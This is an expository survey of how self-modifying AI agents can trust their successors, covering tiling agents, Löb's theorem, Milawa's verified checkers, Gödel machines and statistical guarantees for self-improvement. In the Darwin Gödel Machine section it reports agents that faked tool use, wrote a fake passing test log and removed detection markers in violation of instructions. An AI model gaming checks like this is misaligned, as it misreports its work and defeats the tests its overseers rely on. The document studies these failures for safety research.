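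The definition looks circular, because a description of T₀ has to mention T₁, which has to mention T₂. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. But the simplest version of the sequence is inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives the relevant theorem, crediting it to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a computer can list the theories, and PA can prove as a general law that each one proves the next consistent, then they cannot all be consistent.

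The repair therefore needs a chain of theories that descends at every step, but PA must be unable to prove that it always does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff achieve this by having theory Tₙ vouch for the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, every n passes this test, and a finite calculation can confirm this for any particular n, so each theory does vouch for the next. But PA can't prove that every n passes, because that would prove ZFC consistent. The resulting theories are consistent if ZFC is, and an agent using any of them can approve a successor that uses the next.

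They also prove something false. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows why. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

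The same argument works against any endless chain of theories in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Suppose agent n waits exactly when Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n will press the button.

- Tₙ can reason that either agent n presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it concludes that agent n or a later one presses.
- The same reasoning is available to Tₙ₊₁, which concludes that agent n + 1 or a later one presses.
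- This conclusion is exactly what agent n needs in order to wait, so agent n waits.

All the agents wait, yet every theory in the chain proves that one of them will press the button. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, this can be turned into a specific false statement about numbers. The theories prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, although for any particular number they can prove that it does not.

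*Naturalistic trust among AIs* includes a parable about a mathematician who claims to have proved a theorem by citing his advisor's proof. The advisor's proof relied on her own advisor's, and so on back through infinitely many people, none of whom worked on the theorem itself. A sound proof system rules this out, because each mathematician would have to work in a stronger system than their advisor, and the chain would have to end at someone who did the work. Löb's theorem is therefore a safeguard as well as an obstacle, since an agent using ZFC cannot justify waiting and so presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox.

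### The consistency waterfall

The false belief matters less for a goal such as keeping the tank from overflowing. A consistent theory that contains PA can't prove a false statement of the form "this never happens" if a computer could check each possible occurrence. If the tank overflowed at step 500, a calculation of the first 500 steps would give a proof of this in PA. A theory that contains PA and also proved "the tank never overflows" would therefore contradict itself.

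An agent with this kind of goal therefore needs to know only that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this to build a chain without false beliefs, in work with the researcher Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory is PA plus one axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

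For each n, the calculation succeeds and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The controller can then carry out step 4. If the replacement's theory is consistent and proves that the tank never overflows after action b, then the tank never overflows after b.

The proof that the chain is consistent works inside ZFC and begins by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is PA plus the consistency of PA, the one before that adds the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove all of these consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

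Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that inconsistency and, from it, its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids if ZFC is consistent. So T₀ is consistent. A later theory can't be inconsistent either, because its predecessor would prove it both consistent and inconsistent. The predecessor would then be inconsistent too, and so on back to T₀. Since every theory is consistent, every added axiom is true, so the theories are sound.

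Each theory proves slightly less than the one before it. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, a kind of number that can't decrease forever. Fallenstein uses this to show that from some point on, all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

The chain does not cover goals that require something to happen eventually. No finite calculation can refute the claim that someone will press the button one day, so a consistent theory can prove this claim even if it is false. Łełyk and Walsh have since described an endless chain of sound theories at the next level, called 1-consistency. Each theory in it can trust the next about statements of the form "for every x there is a y", where a computer can check each pair. One such statement is that someone will eventually press the button, if a computer can tell whether a given step is a press. Agents using these theories couldn't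 put off pressing it forever, since one of their sound theories would then have proved a falsehood. But Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh showed that no such chain that a computer can list exists at the level after that, 2-consistency. This rules out an endless chain of sound theories in which each trusts everything the next one proves.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the waterfall to some goals that can be met to different degrees. They give each future step a utility between 0 and 1 and a discount factor. Later steps get smaller factors, and the factors have a finite sum, so after any number of steps the agent can bound how much utility the rest of the future could add. This turns "action a is at least as good as the default" into a claim about every pair of finite horizons, and a computer can check the claim for any one pair. The claim has the same form as "the tank never overflows", so the waterfall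 applies to it.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also contributed the second repair in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, in which every agent in the chain uses the same formal system. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works without knowing the exact type of its input. The agent similarly reasons about a whole number κ (kappa) without knowing its value.

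The agent may act only when it proves that its action is safe for κ steps, which is trivial if κ is zero. Its formal system has a special kind of axiom: if κ is greater than zero, then anything the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The agent knows that a replacement will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, so the axiom lets it conclude that the replacement's action will be safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent can directly check the one step it takes itself. Together these make the κ safe steps that its own rule requires, so it can approve the replacement.

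These axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they state nothing, so they are trivially true. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the system proves is also true when κ is 5. The axioms state only this when κ is 6, so they are true there too. The same reasoning extends to 7 and every later value. An observer outside the system can therefore conclude that the agent will be safe for any number of steps, and so forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it would need to prove its own system sound.

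The agent also can't use κ to put off pressing the button. To justify waiting, it would have to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps, and κ might be zero.

The drawback is that the rule requires safety for only κ steps, while the actual goal is safety for the whole future. If the agent learned that κ was 100, its rule would permit an action that led to disaster at step 101. The method works only because the agent never learns κ, and it is hard to explain why an agent that cares about the whole future should choose its actions by an unknown finite number. A later version for theorem provers, model polymorphism, replaces the number with an unspecified mathematical model.

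### Barnacles

A proof that the goal will hold doesn't show that the successor has no other goals. Suppose the tank controller considers a replacement with two goals, preventing overflows and keeping the control room painted green. The replacement acts only on a proof that its action will achieve both. Any action that achieves both prevents overflows, so the controller's rule approves the replacement. The replacement may then approve a successor that has a third goal as well, such as keeping a brass handle on the valve.

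Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such additions barnacles. After a million generations, the tank has still never overflowed, but the system may be spending nearly all its resources on paint and brass. Every successor passed the test and kept the original goal, yet the agent's values have drifted far.

The designers could require every successor to have an identical goal, but this would exclude not only barnacles but also a successor that stated the same goal in a better language, as the quantum version of the diamond goal does. They could also give the agent a utility function that counts the cost of paint, so that a successor without barnacles scores higher. But a rule that accepts any successor above a fixed score will still accept one with barnacles if it scores high enough.

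### Untrusted proposers and trusted checkers

Barnacles also limit the benefit of separating the part of an agent that proposes actions from the part that approves them. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, a suggester proposes an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as the agent's fallback action, and a verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails or is missing, the agent takes the fallback action, which might be to do nothing.

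The verifier can check a proof whatever its source, so the suggester can be large, clever and poorly understood. It could use rules of thumb, search at random or learn from experience.

This division of labour relies on logic being monotonic, which means that adding information never invalidates a proof. If a proof is valid and its axioms are true, its conclusion holds whatever the suggester left out. Evidence from trials lacks this property. Suppose a suggester offers a new valve controller with an accurate record of 500 successful trials, but leaves out 40 trials in which the tank overflowed. A checker that sees only the successes will overestimate the probability that the controller is safe. To judge the evidence properly, it would need to know how the suggester chose it.

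The suggester still chooses which provable actions the verifier sees. A suggester that happened to favour green paint could offer only successors with the same preference, each with a valid proof, and the verifier would accept them. The arrangement protects only the properties included in the verifier's criterion.

### The extension to expected utility

Real agents can rarely prove that an action will reach a goal, because they don't know enough about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their agents to deterministic environments that the agents only partly know. They also gave what the abstract calls a "very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by probability). They left open which rule a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should follow.

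The obvious candidates all have defects. For example, suppose an agent may act only if it proves that its chance of success is at least 90%. It considers building a successor that will first run a test. Half the time the result will be good, and the successor will then have an action that is certain to succeed. Otherwise its best action will have an 80% chance of success. The overall chance is 90%, so the plan meets the agent's standard. But if the successor follows the same rule, it has no permitted action after a bad result and must fall back on its default. If the default achieves nothing, the overall chance drops to 50%. After a good result, the rule would also let the successor choose an action with a 90% chance of success over the certain one.

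Comparing a successor with a fallback is easier than insisting on the best possible action, which would require the agent to prove that no other successor would do better, including designs nobody has thought of. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can approve a successor of the same design if the new fallback is at least as good as the old one in expectation and the agent can trust the successor's proofs. Their agent uses a fixed definition of expected utility and makes a single observation before it acts. They don't describe how it would revise its probabilities over a long life, or what should happen when later evidence shows that an approval was a mistake. More recent work on tiling for agents that maximise expected utility addresses these questions.

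### Weaver's assertible statements

The mathematician Nik Weaver tried to get around the obstacle by using a different notion of proof. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), he considers a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system the machine uses. The machine is allowed to act if a statement A is true, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Although the machine knows that the assistant makes no mistakes, it can conclude from the report only that A is provable, not that A is true. It therefore has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

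An easy solution is to let the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. This solves the assistant's case, but Weaver found cases that it misses. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that A is provable for each number separately, yet be unable to prove that A holds for all numbers. No consistent system that includes arithmetic can always take this last step, because it could then prove its own consistency.

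Weaver therefore adds the notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system allows the inference from A to "A is assertible", but it does not assume in general that assertible statements are true, or that every claim about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and it avoids Löb's theorem because it does not prove that they are all true. Under what Weaver calls the box rule, if A would permit the machine to take an action, so does "A is assertible". This covers all the cases above. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible.

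The machine thus acts on statements whose truth it can't infer. People can use Weaver's theorem to justify the box rule from outside, much as they can see that an agent reasoning about κ is safe forever.

The rule does not cover a successor that acts on its own, because the machine would have to approve all its successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's solution gives each machine a number, and the machine must prove that the goal is assertible that many times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Each machine's number is one larger than its successor's, forever. Ordinary whole numbers can't do this, since the sequence would reach zero, but no finite part of the sequence is contradictory, so the system remains consistent. The scheme seems open to procrastination. Switching on a successor counts as an action, so every machine could satisfy its rule by switching on the next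 one, without any of them doing the work.

Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard, says the same of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two repairs, and doubts that a standard solution exists unless the problem is changed. One such change is to let the second agent search for proofs but not act, which turns it back into the assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

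The logician Dan Willard took a different approach, using weaker systems of arithmetic. Some of his systems can prove their own consistency, at least for certain styles of proof, because they lack the usual axioms guaranteeing that sums or products always exist. Some can still prove suitably translated versions of everything PA proves about what never happens. An agent using such a system would give up some very basic mathematics to get a proof of consistency, and it would need more than consistency to trust a successor. The waterfall relies on PA's ability to prove that any overflow would have a checkable proof, and a much weaker arithmetic may not be able to prove this.

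### Whether the obstacle matters outside logic

Fallenstein and Soares address whether Löb's theorem matters to an agent that judges its successors by evidence. Their example is a system that Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the theorem's obstacle by assigning probabilities to statements. Fallenstein found that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. The informal argument about the button requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whether or not it uses formal proofs. Switching to probabilities therefore isn't a solution by itself, although other ways of using them, such as logical inductors, may do better.

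Another objection is that nobody can pass a task on forever in the real world. If the button has to be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 can't wait, and the earlier agents can take this into account. Discounting has a similar effect, because an agent that values an early press more than a late one loses value each time it waits.

Deadlines and discounting stop the paradox, but they change what the agent cares about. With a discount of 1% per step, everything from step 1,000 onwards accounts for about 0.004% of the total value of the future. An agent with this goal would accept certain ruin at step 1,000 for a slightly larger gain before then.

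## Theorem provers that verify their own replacements

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that finds and checks formal proofs, usually with human guidance. Unlike the tiling agents, which exist only in theory, Milawa has been built, and it has replaced part of itself ten times, each time after checking a proof that the replacement was safe.

Engineers use theorem provers to verify chips and software, so an error in a prover can affect everything it verifies. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) lists reasoning errors that the developers of ACL2, a widely used prover, fixed in 17 releases between 1998 and 2009. A common remedy is to have the prover write out each proof in tiny steps for a small program to check, but such proofs can become enormous. Davis wanted to establish in advance that a powerful prover could be trusted, so that it wouldn't have to write out these steps.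 He thought it would be unconvincing for the prover alone to verify itself, since this would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa starts with a proof checker called Level 1, which is about 800 lines long and accepts only the most basic steps of a simple logic. People can read the whole program and judge whether it is correct. The full theorem prover is about 100,000 lines long, according to *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011).

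The checker is part of a slightly larger program, the kernel, which keeps the list of accepted theorems. A user can tell the kernel to switch to a new checker, but only after the current checker has accepted a proof of the new one's fidelity claim:

*For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of a formula, then there is a Level 1 proof of the same formula.*

For example, suppose someone has proved "A or B" and needs "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for swapping the two halves, but it accepts "not A, or A" as an axiom and has a rule that combines this with "A or B" to give "B or A". The Level 2 checker accepts the swap as a single step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that expands any such swap into Level 1 steps, and proved that the result is always a valid proof of the right formula. Level 2 can then accept swaps without running the function, because the longer proof is certain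 to exist.

Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind. One of them, which regroups "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", replaces eight Level 1 steps. The fidelity proof for Level 2 had to use only Level 1 steps. It needed 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) reports that it was unclear early in the project whether anyone could produce such a proof in practice.

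### Eleven levels

A Level 1 proof that the whole prover is safe would have been far too large to construct, so Davis added intermediate checkers. Starting at Level 2, each level checks the fidelity proof for the next, up to Level 11. A single Level 11 step can apply a sequence of the prover's methods.

Davis and Myreen show the effect on one example, a proof about the part of the prover that evaluates expressions. They measure the proof's size in conses, the pairs that the programming language Lisp uses to build data.

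| Level | What it adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | too large to build | – |
| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of which terms are equivalent | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
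| 7 | Full case-splitting method | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of how terms were simplified | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Simplification by unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Simplification by conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof becomes about 300 times smaller, and the time to check it falls from nearly nine hours to under three minutes. The improvement is uneven because a new level helps only with proofs that use its new steps. Checking this proof takes longer at Level 5 than at Level 4.

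The complete chain contains 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 gigabytes. Davis found the proofs with the Level 11 prover while it was still unverified, then translated each one into a form that the level below could check. The prover thus served as what Fallenstein and Soares call the suggester. A language model could serve as the suggester instead, with no change to the checker.

Logic cannot rule out a computer malfunction during proof checking, so Davis tried to run the whole chain on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp system. Eleven runs finished, taking between 19 hours and 13 days. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory, but no run rejected a proof.

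### Why the Löbian obstacle does not arise

The fidelity claim states that a Level 1 proof exists, not that the formula is true. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about the truth of its own theorems, but it doesn't prevent the system from proving that one checker accepts only what another could accept. The simplest case is an exact copy of Level 1, whose fidelity claim is easy to prove because anything the copy accepts is already a Level 1 proof. Milawa can thus approve a successor as strong as itself, which the water tank's controller could not do.

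Trust also doesn't weaken along the chain. When Level 2 accepts the fidelity proof for Level 3, Level 2's own fidelity implies that a Level 1 proof of the same claim exists, even if it is too large for any computer to store. If Level 1's logic is sound, then Level 3 accepts only Level 1 theorems. The same reasoning would apply to a billionth level. The risk that the logic is unsound doesn't grow with each level, so the guarantee lasts unless the machine malfunctions.

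Each replacement makes Milawa faster, but no level can prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. For example, Milawa could not switch to a checker with an extra axiom stating that Level 1's logic is consistent. The axiom is true, but Level 1 can't prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The new checker would therefore accept a formula that has no Level 1 proof, which would make its fidelity claim false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false claim.

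Someone outside the system still has to establish that Level 1's logic is sound, because consistency alone would not make the switches safe. A consistent but unsound logic could prove a false claim of the form "for every x there is a proof p", and the kernel would then install a checker that accepts formulas Level 1 can't prove.

Under Steinhardt's proposal, the agent would choose modifications that are easy to verify, but it would keep its original checker forever. An agent built like Milawa could replace its checker with a faster one, provided the faster one approved only actions that the original could have proved safe. The designers, rather than the agent itself, would conclude that these actions were safe, much as people justify Weaver's box rule from outside.

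Fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe to install. Such a checker trivially satisfies the fidelity claim, but the kernel could accept no new theorems once it was installed. An agent that judged successors only by fidelity might likewise approve one that did nothing.

### The proof down to machine code

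Davis had justified Level 1's logic with a mathematical argument written for people to read. Davis and Myreen replaced this with a formal proof in HOL4, a separate theorem prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code follow the logic, and that the software that runs this code does so correctly.

The last and hardest part was verifying the runtime system that a Lisp program depends on, which manages memory and translates the program into instructions for the processor. Existing runtimes were far too large to verify, so Davis and Myreen built their own, called Jitawa, from 8,200 verified machine instructions. Finally, they proved that for every possible input, Milawa will either stop with an error message or print only true theorems, whatever checkers the user has installed.

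HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which is stronger. John Harrison also needed a stronger logic than the one he was checking when he verified HOL Light, another prover for HOL. He had to add an axiom to prove ordinary HOL consistent. Without it, he could prove only a weakened version consistent.

A fidelity claim in Milawa describes a mathematical function, but after the switch to a new checker, the computer runs a compiled program with the same name. If the two differed, the kernel could install an unsafe checker even though the proof was correct. Davis and Myreen proved that the program always matches the function. An agent that approves successors by reading their source code would need a similar guarantee about its compiler and hardware.

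Davis and Myreen's work uncovered two small bugs in Milawa's kernel, both of which also appear in the text of Davis's dissertation. The kernel was meant to be simple enough to be obviously correct, but many careful people had read the code without noticing the bugs. Davis and Myreen could see no way to use either one to prove something false. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

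The guarantee still depends on HOL4 having no bugs that affect the proof, the processor matching its mathematical description, the operating system not interfering, and the formal definitions expressing what their authors intended.

Other researchers have applied the same methods to stronger provers. In a Cambridge dissertation, Kumar (2016) verified a compiler for the programming language CakeML and a kernel for higher-order logic designed to run on it. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light verified down to its machine code. These projects make the first checker more trustworthy, but they don't produce a chain in which each checker verifies the next.

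### Reflection in HOL and model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on the inference from "this statement is provable" to "this statement is true", which Milawa avoids. Their 2015 paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, describes an implementation in HOL4. The implementation assumes that a certain very large set exists, which lets HOL4 construct a model of higher-order logic, a mathematical universe in which all the logic's axioms hold. Everything the logic proves is true in this model. HOL4 then proves that the statement means the same thing inside the model as outside, so the statement must be true.

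This works only for proofs that don't use the assumption about the large set. An agent could start with several such assumptions, but each successor would have one fewer, as in the countdown from T₇. One of the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers asked why a finite chain wouldn't be enough. Soares replied that finite chains help but don't address the underlying problem. MIRI was studying the failure to learn what was missing from current models of reasoning, and had no agents that needed only a long enough chain before they could run.

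Model polymorphism removes the countdown. It assumes an infinite hierarchy of models, each contained in a larger one, and the agent reasons about one of them without knowing which. Whatever its successor proves about an unspecified model also holds in the next smaller one, so the agent can rely on the successor. Both agents can follow the same rule, as in parametric polymorphism, which uses an unknown number κ.

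The reviewers saw this as an early step. An external reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar used self-updating programs as motivation but never tried the method on one. The paper also seemed to lack a program inside HOL for checking encoded proofs, which a self-updating system would need. The reviewer considered the work high-risk and high-reward, and could not predict whether it would work at scale. Soares agreed with this overview.

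Another reviewer was unsure whether model polymorphism counted as a contribution of the paper. Soares said the idea had already been through peer review in 2014, and that the main reason for selecting the paper was Kumar's work on the theorem prover. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but by September 2016 it was moving slowly because HOL itself needed more development. According to Soares, MIRI wanted to encourage developers of verification tools to make those tools suitable for systems that change themselves.

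### What carries over to an agent's values

Milawa shows that a computer can carry out a chain of verified replacements, and that people can trust a very large program by trusting a much smaller one. Milawa's success depends on an exact standard. The 800 lines of Level 1 determine whether any given object is a proof, so the claim that a later checker keeps the original standard has a precise meaning. Nobody has written a comparable program for deciding whether an action respects human values, and if the first program in a chain were flawed, its flaws would carry over to its replacements.

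Milawa also works in an unusually simple environment. It reads and prints text on a machine whose relevant instructions its developers have described mathematically. An agent that acts in the world would need premises about people, institutions and physical events, and these premises could become false as the agent's actions changed its surroundings. Fidelity to the original checker would then guarantee only that each successor's conclusions followed from the original premises.

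People also designed all of Milawa's levels. Davis worked out the fidelity argument in ACL2 before translating it, and chose each level's new rules by measuring what made proofs long. This supports Steinhardt's view that verification is practical when designers choose modifications with verification in mind. It is weaker evidence about Fallenstein's millionth agent, whose design no person would understand.

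The method is more promising for parts of an agent that have exact specifications, such as a compiler, a sorting routine or the checker itself. It is doubtful that this would cover enough of an advanced AI. One of MIRI's reviewers thought people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. Soares largely agreed, and guessed that MIRI and the reviewers really disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning.

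## Gödel machines: from proofs to statistical tests

Milawa's checkers only have to preserve a fixed standard of proof. The Gödel machine is a design for an agent that would rewrite itself only after proving the much more ambitious claim that the rewrite will increase its success in the world. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines*, ten years before the exchange between Yudkowsky and Steinhardt. Nobody has run a full version, and later systems that share the name use tests instead of proofs.

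### Axioms and proof search

The machine's program has two parts. One acts in the environment, and may be quite bad at it to begin with. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware moves from one state to the next
- what computation and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward
- how the environment may respond, with probabilities where necessary
- arithmetic, probability theory and operations on strings of symbols
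- the machine's initial state, including its own code
- the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

It isn't circular for the code to include its own description, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The searcher looks for a new program and a proof of a target theorem, which states that switching immediately to the new program has higher utility than keeping the current one. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may then overwrite everything, including the searcher.

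In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, because otherwise it will go hungry. It can plan the details of the next day later.

A Gödel machine may change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the current function. It would therefore usually keep its goal, but in the standard version that goal is to maximise reward. A change that counts as an improvement could then delete most of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber notes that this might happen if the most rewarding behaviour were to repeat one simple action forever.

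### The sense in which a switch is optimal

A machine that doesn't rewrite itself keeps searching, so the target theorem compares a rewrite with everything the search might still find. Suppose the machine's present policy is worth 100 units of reward, and a rewrite that deletes the searcher is worth 110. If continuing the search is worth 125, because the machine will probably find something better, the target theorem for this rewrite is false. A machine with true axioms can't prove it, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states the general result that any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

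"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the searcher. If the searcher would need a million years to find an excellent program, a mediocre one found today may be the optimal choice. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, as with Milawa's logic.

He also considers what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the first proof already covers every later rewrite, because the utility of a switch includes all its consequences. The first proof therefore has to establish a lot. If the new program will rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine has to prove that acting on such proofs is beneficial, which is the step that the tank controller couldn't take because of Löb's theorem. Some proofs can avoid this step. If switching and not switching lead to the same state by tomorrow, and one collects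 extra reward on the way, the later rewrites are the same in both cases and cancel out. They don't cancel so easily when the rewrite changes the proof searcher.

### Why nobody has run a full version

The first obstacle is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many proof-generating programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. With 20 possible instructions, a program 30 instructions long would get about one part in 10³⁹ of the time. The machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to use the slow version to find the proof for that rewrite.

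Useful proofs may also be out of reach for practical systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial. Even a tool that runs tests may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained and what task it faces.

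Schmidhuber recognised that real hardware makes errors, and suggested that a realistic machine would prove statements that hold only with some probability. He gave no bound on how these errors would add up over many rewrites. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argued that ethical properties of AI systems would be difficult to prove, and proposed estimating the probability of failure and minimising it instead. For a long chain of self-modifications, these estimates would have to be accurate and add up to a small total.

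According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until capable agents based on large language models appeared. The practical systems that followed relax the proof requirement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. Its language model stays fixed, and the agent modifies the code around it, such as its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

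After 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues found that the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests how well agents fix problems in real software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-improvement or without the archive did worse.

The top score among 80 agents is partly luck. If 80 agents each had a long-run success rate of 40%, and each was tested on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the best would score about 48% on average. A gain of 30 points is too large to explain this way, but a gain of two or three points from a single change could easily be noise.

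The system also assumes that agents with better coding scores are better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this method as an approximation to the Gödel machine ideal. It is closer to the target theorem, which counts the effects of later rewrites. Neither system limits the total chance of accepting a harmful change.

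*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes a case in which the score rose without the intended behaviour. Some agents pretended to use tools. One wrote a fake log showing that its tests had run and passed, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked. The researchers then created a score for this kind of hallucination and asked the system to improve that score. Many of the resulting modifications addressed the problem. Others, including one that achieved a perfect score, removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect fake tool use, although the instructions forbade this.

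The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change. The agents couldn't modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but they could modify the markers. A test can provide a guarantee only if the agent can't modify anything the test relies on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure for making improvements.

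### An error budget for endless tests

Even a test that the agent can't tamper with will sometimes accept a bad change by chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured how often this happens when an agent accepts every change that scores higher on a validation set. On average, 45.59% of the accepted changes were worse than what they replaced.

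A stricter test at each step doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the chances of error still accumulate. The designers can instead use an error budget, with a total chance of error a, and allow the k-th proposal a false-acceptance chance of

αₖ = 6a/(π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these chances add up to a. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most a, however many proposals the agent tests.

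Hoeffding's inequality shows how much data each test needs. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same n randomly chosen tasks, and the differences between their scores lie in a range of width w. The agent accepts the new version if the average difference is at least m. If the new version is really no better, the chance of this is at most exp(−2nm²/w²). Setting this equal to αₖ gives

n = (w²/2m²) × ln(π²k²/6a)

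With a = 0.05, w = 1 and m = 0.01, the results are:

| Proposal | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 17,500 |
| 1,000th | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 86,500 |
| 1 millionth | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 155,600 |
| 1 billionth | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 225,000 |

The billionth test needs only about 13 times as many samples as the first, because the sample size depends on k only through a logarithm. All billion tests together need about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples, which would take about seven years at a million samples per second. If both versions get each task either right or wrong, the differences run from −1 to 1, and the sample counts and running time are four times larger. A new version with a true gain of 0.01 will pass only about half the time, but one with a gain of 0.02 will almost always pass.

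Each test must use fresh, independent samples that the tester draws after the proposal is final. The agent can then use everything it has learned from earlier tests to make its next proposal. Because the tester runs its own trials, the proposer can't hide failures as the valve controller's suggester did. A simple, fixed procedure can therefore judge proposals from any source, trusted or not, as it can with proofs.

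### E-values and tests that can stop at any time

The Hoeffding test fixes the number of samples in advance. A tester who looks at the results after every task and stops as soon as they are favourable will accept too many bad changes. But stopping early would often save a lot of work, because a large improvement may be obvious after a few hundred tasks.

An e-value lets the tester check the evidence as often as they like. It can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes a fifth of their current money on the new version before each task. Their wealth grows by 20% if the new version does better and shrinks by 20% if it does worse. When the new version is no better on average, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The tester can therefore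 accept the new version whenever the wealth reaches £20. Here, a high value of the supermartingale is evidence in favour of the change.

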